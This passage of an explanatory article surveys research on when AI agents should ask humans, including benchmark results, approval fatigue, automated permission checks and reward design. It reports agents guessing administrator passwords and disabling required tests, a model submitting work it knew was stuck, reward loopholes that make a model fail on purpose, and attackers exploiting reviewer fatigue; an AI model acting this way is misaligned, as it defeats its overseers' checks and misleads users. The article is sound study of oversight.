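A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human. It compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns the prepared answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

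The benchmark's main score for asking, Ask-F1, combines precision *P*, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall *R*, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The earlier agent that asked fifty questions to fill four of five gaps has a precision of 8% and a recall of 80%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas a simple average of precision and recall would be 44%.

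Ask-F1 doesn't account for how bad an error is compared with a question, so it can rank the worse agent higher. Suppose a task has four gaps and fails unless the agent fills them all. One agent asks two questions, each of which fills a gap, and stops, for an Ask-F1 of 67%. Another asks 16 questions and fills all four gaps, for an Ask-F1 of 40%. The second agent asks 14 more questions but avoids the failure, so it is better whenever a failure is worse than 14 questions.

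### The first results

The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three runs, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
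| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

Each of these four models passed less than 10% of the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so many general programming conventions that they fill gaps in software tasks with confident guesses, while they recognise gaps in a specialised database more easily.

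The pass rates understate how well the models ask, because one unfilled gap fails the whole task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs. Given three runs per task, it would succeed at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual score of 39.3%. To resolve all four gaps in 90% of runs, it would need a 97% chance on each.

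Trinh and colleagues also had a model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and the causes differed by model family. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it used a database column despite having written in its notes that the column did not exist. Being able to ask hardly changed how these models failed.

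Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to count. Without the question tool, it often explored the database but never ran the query it needed. With the tool, failures of this type fell from 28 to 3 among those classified, and failures from a badly specified query fell from 19 to 14.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. It did this in 9 of 20 alignment failures (45%) on database tasks when it had no way to ask, and in 8 of 20 (40%) when it had the question tool. The model evidently didn't always ask when it noticed a problem, though the numbers are very small.

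Most gaps became visible only after work began. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and the question tool. An agent required to ask all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of these gaps.

### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. On Trinh and colleagues' public leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 79.7% of all tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 77.3% and Grok 4.7 passed 76.0%. Each score has a margin of error of more than four points, so the scores do not reliably rank these three models. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 62.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%.

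It's hard to say exactly how much models have improved since April. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.4 scores about 9% in both. Even measured from 38.3%, the best score has doubled. Some of the gain may come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Pass rates also don't measure how many irrelevant questions the newer models asked.

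Models that do well on fully specified tasks still often fail when information is missing. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose software tasks are fully specified. The same model passed 57.0% of HiL-Bench, where tasks lack needed information. The two benchmarks use different tasks and software, so the 42-point gap only roughly measures how much poor asking lowers a model's score.

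### The effect of software and instructions

The leaderboard runs nearly all models in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Commercial coding agents use other harnesses. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of these in May 2026. With default settings, GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks in Codex, compared with 29% in the original harness, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3% in Claude Code, compared with 27%. Some of the products strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to doing the work.

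The researchers then added a second question tool and detailed instructions about when to ask. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code reached only 15%. Codex responded most to blunt wording, such as a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask. Claude Code responded more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the code held the answer. That clause is sensible in ordinary work, and removing it could cause needless questions when the code does hold the answer.

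Instructions also made a difference in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), which offered agents a tool for reporting defects. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool in 15.6% of runs, and in 46.7% when the researchers also gave it a policy. For Claude Fable 5, the policy raised use only from 11.1% to 17.8%. Each figure comes from 45 runs, so the smaller increase is a difference of three runs.

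*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on tasks with unclear or missing information. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Rates of asking varied more between harnesses than between models, mainly because of NullClaw.

### How sure a model is before it acts

A model may rarely ask because its success estimate *p* is too high, or because it is willing to act at a low *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the two separately in eight models. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a guest kept a hotel booking. Each case came with a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the model chose whether to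 act on its answer or escalate.

The researchers compared cases with different hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which is its implied escalation threshold. If human answers are always right, each threshold also implies how many questions the model would ask to avoid one error.

| Model | Implied threshold | Implied cost of an error, in questions |
|---|---|---|
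| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A threshold over 100% would mean that a model escalates more than half the time even when it is certain to be right, which can't be justified if asking has any cost. Such a threshold comes from extending a straight line beyond the data, so it is better read as "very cautious". The basic prompt didn't include any costs, so none of the other thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would get far more escalations without changing its instructions. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

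To estimate how accurate each model believed it was, the researchers removed the hints and measured how often it escalated. If it escalated as often as it had with hints of 90% accuracy, they took its belief to be 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations (66%) of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimated belief averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The method is indirect, and some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, so individual estimates may be far off.

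The researchers also told two of the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. They then counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the costs and time to reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. The prompt gave the models an accuracy figure, so they mostly had to compare it with a threshold rather than estimate *p* themselves. All eight models predate the leading models of late 2026, and thresholds differed too much within model families to be a good guide to newer models.

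### Which gaps agents ask about

Every planted gap in HiL-Bench requires a question. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also includes gaps that agents can fill alone. The researchers removed one or two pieces of information from existing tasks, then ran agents on each task several times. Of the 285 tasks they kept, agents always failed 121 without the information, had mixed results on 94, and still succeeded reliably on 70. Agents therefore didn't need to ask a question on about a quarter of the tasks.

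In these tests, from February 2026, agents regained much of their lost performance when they could ask questions. On tool-use tasks with two pieces of information removed, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 38.7%, and rose to 80.6% when it could ask. Vague wording could be harder to handle than an omission, because a phrase such as "the file" often led the agent to guess confidently, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

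Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in a simulated company in which agents decided for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task lacked some information, so we can't conclude from the 52% alone that it asked too much. A clearer fault was that the agents asked late. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude. In the researchers' tool-use tests, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value by then.

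Agents rarely asked about limits on what they were allowed to do. With complete instructions, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested finished the task and obeyed its rules in 76.5% of runs. When the researchers left out the rules, agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs, but broke at least one rule in every run they finished. The researchers estimated the effect of answering agents' questions by replacing each run that included a question with the same agent's results under complete instructions. Answers would have raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the rules were. Since no run without the rules succeeded, the 3.2-point gain implies that agents asked questions in only about 4% of those runs.

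That isn't necessarily poor judgement, because an agent with no sign that a rule exists has little reason to ask about it. A user who wants certain data left alone should say so at the start, or have software block access to it.

### Obstacles that only a human can remove

Sometimes the agent knows what to do but can't do it, for instance because the files it must edit are locked. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added faults like this to 102 software repairs and recorded 19,371 runs with eight models. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help.

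When a fault needed outside help, agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps. Agents could finish honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified, but some tried to guess administrator passwords or disabled the tests they had to pass. Every such attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

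Giving agents a tool for escalating to a human, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that used all 80 steps to 6.7%. Among runs with enough evidence, the share with unsafe attempts fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. GPT-5.6 Terra escalated in 93.7% of the blocked runs and Qwen3-Coder 30B in 19.7%. The Qwen model still rarely ran out of steps, because it usually submitted its work as unverified.

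The tool also caused some needless escalations. In nine runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, GPT-5.6 Terra escalated with no repair. Its success rate on faults that clear by themselves fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

An escalation also has to give the human enough information to act on. GPT-5.6 Terra graded 3,149 of the messages and judged that 74.1% did. The weaker messages nearly always named the obstacle but left out what the agent had already changed or tested. Terra gave its own messages the highest pass rate, 92.1%. The researchers had hidden which model wrote each message, but a model may still favour its own style.

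### What the simulated humans leave out

The human in HiL-Bench replies at once and always gives the right answer to a question it accepts, so human reliability *q* is close to 1 and the agent loses no time waiting. Real users may not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which questions users can answer, though it also uses a simulated user. Real staff are also sometimes busy. Wang and colleagues point to the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules that staff can adjust when they are short-handed. An agent that scores well on HiL-Bench could still ask far too often when staff are busy.

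In other ways, the simulated human is harder to deal with than a real one. If it accepts each relevant question 91% of the time, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps has only a 69% chance of getting all four answers on the first try. The simulated human also fills at most one gap per question, so an agent that sensibly merges two questions gets only one answer, whereas a real developer would probably answer both.

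Gaps are also far more common in the benchmark than in most real work. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 subtasks have a gap, and that an agent asks a question on 90% of those and on 10% of the complete ones. It would ask 45 useful questions and 95 needless ones. HiL-Bench has no complete tasks on which the agent could ask, so it can't measure how often an agent would do so.

Most of these tests count only two responses, asking or acting. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) adds a third for research agents, stating an assumption and carrying on. This is often the best choice when the user will see the assumption and can easily correct the result. HiL-Bench would count it as a failure unless the assumption was right. The tests also don't measure whether a subagent can get its question to a human through the agents above it.

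## How reliable human answers are when requests pile up

The escalation threshold and HiL-Bench both treat human reliability *q* as fixed. With real people, *q* depends on how many requests they have already received, what each request shows them and what kind of answer it needs. Most of the evidence concerns approval requests, in which an agent names an action, such as running a command, and the user allows or refuses it.

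### Approval rates and detection rates

Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure measures how carefully people read the requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% deserved refusal.

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, an automated check in which a language model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

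Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This is the most direct evidence that volume lowers *q*, but it isn't conclusive. Testers who click quickly may also get through more requests, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Still, fatigue can't be the main problem if testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

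A reviewer like this can have a high average *q*. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is dangerous, and the reviewer refuses 13.6% of those and approves everything else. The reviewer would be right 99.1% of the time, but someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.0%. For approvals, a designer should therefore measure *q* on the dangerous requests alone.

### Habituation and automation bias

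Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real decline may be larger.

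People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which researchers call habituation. In security work, where staff face long queues of alarms, habituation is part of alert fatigue. Automation bias is a separate problem, in which people defer to an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. It can affect even someone who has received only one request.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of checks in two others, and passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the remaining two. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where they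 missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Participants who were better at Python caught more defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not.

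In everyday use, people tend to move from approving each step to correcting the agent afterwards. Anthropic's data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The share of steps that users interrupt also rises, from about 5% to 9%. In the real sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back against the agent's response after roughly 46% of prompts. Users can correct a bad fix to the settings window this way, but correction comes too late if the agent has deleted a database.

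### When more requests make results worse

If each request makes a person a little less reliable, it also lowers the value of all the others. The following curve uses invented numbers. An agent has a 50% chance of getting each subtask right alone, an error costs 100, and a question costs 5. The human's reliability starts at 95% and falls by 0.4 percentage points for each request made that day. With *n* requests, the total gain over never asking is

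*n* × [100 × (0.95 − 0.004*n* − 0.50) − 5] = 40*n* − 0.4*n*².

| Requests per day | *q* | Gain per request | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 36 | 360 |
| 25 | 85% | 30 | 750 |
| 50 | 75% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 75 | 65% | 10 | 750 |
| 100 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 47% | −8 | −960 |

The best number of requests is 50, but agents that apply the threshold to each decision separately will send more. At 75 requests, *q* is still 65%, so the threshold is 60% and an agent would still ask about a subtask with a 50% chance of success. If every agent follows this rule, they will keep asking until they reach 100 requests, when the entire gain has disappeared.

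To stop at 50 requests, the agent has to include the harm that each request does to the other answers. At 50, one more request lowers *q* by 0.4 points on about 50 answers, which adds an expected loss of 20. This raises the total loss from the request from 5 to 25 and lowers the threshold to 50%. A subagent can't calculate this alone because it has no count of the requests other agents have sent to the same person.

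Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found the same pattern in a simulation of approval requests. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the agent sent 64% of its actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent them all. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding a malicious action among 50 harmless ones, which gave it a 40% chance of approval if the agent sent most routine actions for review. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and aren't measurements of real people.

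People can also stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. According to the paper, users choose this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session.

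### Why fewer requests may not be enough

People don't necessarily review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

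| How the group gave permission | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Reviewed actions that an automated check flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set general rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group with its own rules mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it saw. However, a session of 18 actions may be too short to cause much fatigue, and some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group asked to review every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might want.

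These people blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, even though the actions were less obviously harmful. One likely reason is that supervising was their whole job, while the testers were coding when the request appeared. The requests also described each action in plain language. So *q* can differ greatly between two kinds of approval, even before volume has any effect.

Asking too seldom can also slow the user down. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause for confirmation by weighing the time each check takes against the work a late correction would waste. In a test with 48 participants, this schedule reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred it.

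### Approvals and real questions

None of these studies measured how reliably people answer questions that only they can answer, such as which of two half-built storage methods the team wants to keep. The 13.6% figure is a poor guide to that, because clicking "yes" on an approval request is an easy default that lets the work continue and is usually right. A question with two plausible options has no such default, and the developer may know the answer without working out what a command would do.

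Users seem to respond differently when there is more to decide. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely, or the plans may be wrong more often.

A high volume of requests could still lower *q* for real questions, because a tired developer may pick the first option on the list, and approvals and questions compete for the same person's attention. Wording could matter too. "I'll keep the first storage method, OK?" turns a question into an approval request and encourages a quick click, while "Which method does the team want to keep?" requires a choice. A designer should therefore estimate *q* separately for each kind of request.

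### Requests that people can check

Approval requests often leave out what the user needs to know. Most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that clears temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, first runs a command in an isolated copy of the project and lists the effects, such as changed files, secrets read and attempted network connections. A language model then uses this list to decide whether to allow the command. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. When the harm was hidden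 inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%.

This is good evidence for showing effects as well as commands, but a model read the lists, so we don't know how much they would help people. Clear information alone isn't enough to prevent mistaken approvals. Yan's participants saw the amount, recipient or data involved in each action, and those who reviewed every action still approved 40% of the unrequested ones.

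Combining many small approvals into one plan gives the user fewer decisions and more context for each. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people catch more of the dangerous actions when they review plans. A user can't tell from a plan to "clean up the project" what a particular cleanup command will delete, so destructive commands still need their own check.

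A system that learns from approvals could make matters worse. The prototype in *Hedwig* (2026) inferred from a simulated user's 95% approval rate that the user wanted fewer check-ins, so it stopped asking about low-risk plans but kept its checks for riskier work. But if the average user approves 97% of requests, nearly everyone would seem to want fewer check-ins. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

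### Automated checks and shared blind spots

An automated check can handle routine actions, and in Anthropic's trial, auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Adding human review would have helped very little. Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands instead of 89.0%. A reviewer who saw only a few difficult cases might do better, but the trial didn't test that.

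The check does less well on mistakes that agents make in real work. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

The main objection is that the check may make the same mistakes as the agent. In Anthropic's tests, a Claude model judged a Claude agent's actions, and *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language-model evaluators can favour outputs like their own. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check so that they can't sway its decision, but this doesn't help when both misread the user in the same way. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, which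 is the same mistake an overeager agent makes.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on requests that were deliberately unclear about an action's target or scope. It missed 81% of the actions that went too far. The model never checked more than a third of all the actions, because auto mode allows edits to project files without a check. These requests were much harder than ordinary work, but they are also the kind that most require the agent to ask what the user meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

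## Training an agent to ask at the right times

To ask at the right times, an agent needs a success estimate *p* that is calibrated and separates likely successes from likely failures. It also has to adjust its escalation threshold correctly when *L*, *c* or *q* changes. Training can improve one of these abilities without improving the other.

Most of this training uses reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high rewards.

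### What simple rewards teach

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. An agent with a 10% chance of success gets an average reward of 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it admits that it is stuck, so it learns to guess. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with seven that also depend on the model's stated confidence. The simple reward generally produced the most overconfident models.

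The same reward can lead an agent to ask needlessly if a simulated human answers questions without any penalty for asking. With *q* at 95%, an agent with a 90% chance of success gets more reward by asking, although it should act under the values in the earlier example (*L* = 100, *c* = 10). A bonus for every question would make this worse, much as a bonus for every successful subagent led agents to start unnecessary subagents.

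A better reward subtracts *L* for a wrong result and *c* for each question. If the simulated human is as reliable as the real one, an agent that maximises this reward will ask whenever *p* is below the threshold. But this training fixes *L* and *c*, so a company whose staff are busier or whose errors do more harm would have to retrain the agent. If the agent instead learns to state an accurate *p*, ordinary software can compare it with the current threshold.

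### Why honest probabilities score best

A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to an agent that states its true chance of being right. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The table compares the average squared and unsquared gaps for an agent that is right 70% of the time. Lower is better for both.

| Stated probability | Average squared gap | Average plain gap |
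|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The agent does best under the Brier score by stating 70%, but under the plain gap by claiming certainty. In general, an agent that states *s* when its true chance is *p* has an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*s* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on what the agent states, and it is zero when *s* equals *p*.

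An agent rewarded only on its Brier score can get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with this reward on four sets of maths and reading questions, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four.

Damani and colleagues closed the loophole by also rewarding correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives their formula:

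reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated probability − outcome)²

An honest agent's expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is 0.49 when *p* is 70% and 0.64 when it is 80%, so getting more answers right always raises its expected reward.

If the Brier penalty counts double, the honest agent expects a reward of 2*p*² − *p*. This is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the agent would do better to fail on purpose and state 0%, for a reward of zero. With this doubled penalty, Tan and colleagues saw accuracy on one reading test fall from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On one set of maths problems it fell to almost zero, while on another it hardly changed.

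Tan and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule is safe if, at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Damani and colleagues' formula meets this condition because both earn 0 at a stated probability of 0%. The doubled penalty doesn't meet it, since a right answer then earns −1 and a wrong one 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* attributes the formula's safety to the Brier score being bounded (the penalty can't grow without limit), but the doubled penalty is bounded too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

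### Confidence during a long job

An agent has to judge its chances of success partway through a job. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The model attempted each simulated household task six times. A Brier reward compared the confidence stated at each step with the attempt's final outcome.

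Training reduced the average gap between the agent's stated and observed success rates from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the reward version. The agent completed about 20% of its tasks both before and after training. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had almost no gap.

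The agent also got somewhat better at separating successes from failures. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But it had mainly learned which *tasks* it would fail. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, it was no better than before at telling them apart. In a second set of text games, it improved at this, but only in the first few steps.

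An agent that recognises a task is hard can ask a human before starting. To ask at the right time during the task, it has to notice that its current attempt is going wrong, and there is much weaker evidence that training can teach this.

### Rewarding the questions themselves

Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on HiL-Bench, where every task has several gaps that only the simulated human can fill. They used Qwen3 32B, with 120 training tasks and 30 held-out tasks in each of two domains, software and databases. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had asked about.

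On the held-out tasks, the trained model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This is good evidence that training can improve how agents ask, but each domain had only 30 held-out tasks, so one task changes the pass rate by 3.3 points and small gains are uncertain.

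Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, but the transfer between domains has a simpler possible explanation. Every task in both domains had gaps, and the same simulated human answered the questions, so a model that had only learned to expect several gaps and ask specific questions would also improve in both. Testing the trained model on tasks without gaps would help distinguish between the two explanations.

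The reward also encourages speculative questions. On a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new gap adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total. A miss subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%. Yet, like Ask-F1, the reward can still favour an agent that asks too little. Passing the task adds nothing to the reward. An agent that asks two good questions and then stops asking scores 1.1, while one that asks 16 questions and fills all four gaps scores 1.0, although only the second can pass the task.

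*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains an agent on a mixture of clear and unclear questions, most of them clear. The method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the one for a good answer. The first depends on when the agent asks. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an unclear question and loses 0.3 for either not asking about an unclear question or asking about a clear one.

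The second reward concerns what to ask. A separate copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the change in the logarithm of that probability when the reply is included, within set limits. A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 60% gives a reward of 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33. In one example, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table has figures for two years. If the agent asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only restates the question, but if it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the missing year.

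The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables. The answer score measures word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1.

| Rewards added | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| When to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| What to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

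Training with both rewards gave the best answers but also the most needless clarifying questions. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are unclear. If the test set has the same share, about 60% of the best model's clarifying questions were needless. Whether that is acceptable depends on *c*, which the reward doesn't include. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Learning the arithmetic but not the estimate

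DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model in the other half of the skill, responding to costs. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to take a prediction's accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating.

The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and comment moderation, and errors in them were 2 to 50 times as bad as escalating. After training, the model chose correctly in 98–100% of cases in every test. It scored 100% on film recommendations, which were not in the training examples, so it had learned a general procedure.

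When the researchers left the accuracy out of the prompt, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but invented an accuracy figure, typically 75–85%.

Even the 84% overstates the model's ability to decide when to escalate. If an error is twice as bad as escalating, the threshold for acting without escalating is 50%, and if it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. Any accuracy estimate between 75% and 85% leads to the same choice in each case, so the model can choose correctly without a precise estimate. If an error is four times as bad, the threshold is 75% and the estimate matters, and the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. It had learned how to set the threshold but not how to estimate its own accuracy, so it would still need a separately trained *p*.

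### Finding out whether a question was needed

To reward good questions, a trainer has to know what would have happened if the agent hadn't asked. The outcome of the original run isn't enough to tell, because an agent that asked and succeeded might have succeeded anyway.

The same problem can distort *p*. Suppose an agent would get half of its hard subtasks right on its own, but it asks for help with all of them and gets 95% right. If the trainer uses those outcomes as labels, the agent will learn that it is 95% reliable on hard subtasks and may stop asking. The labels for *p* have to come from runs without help.

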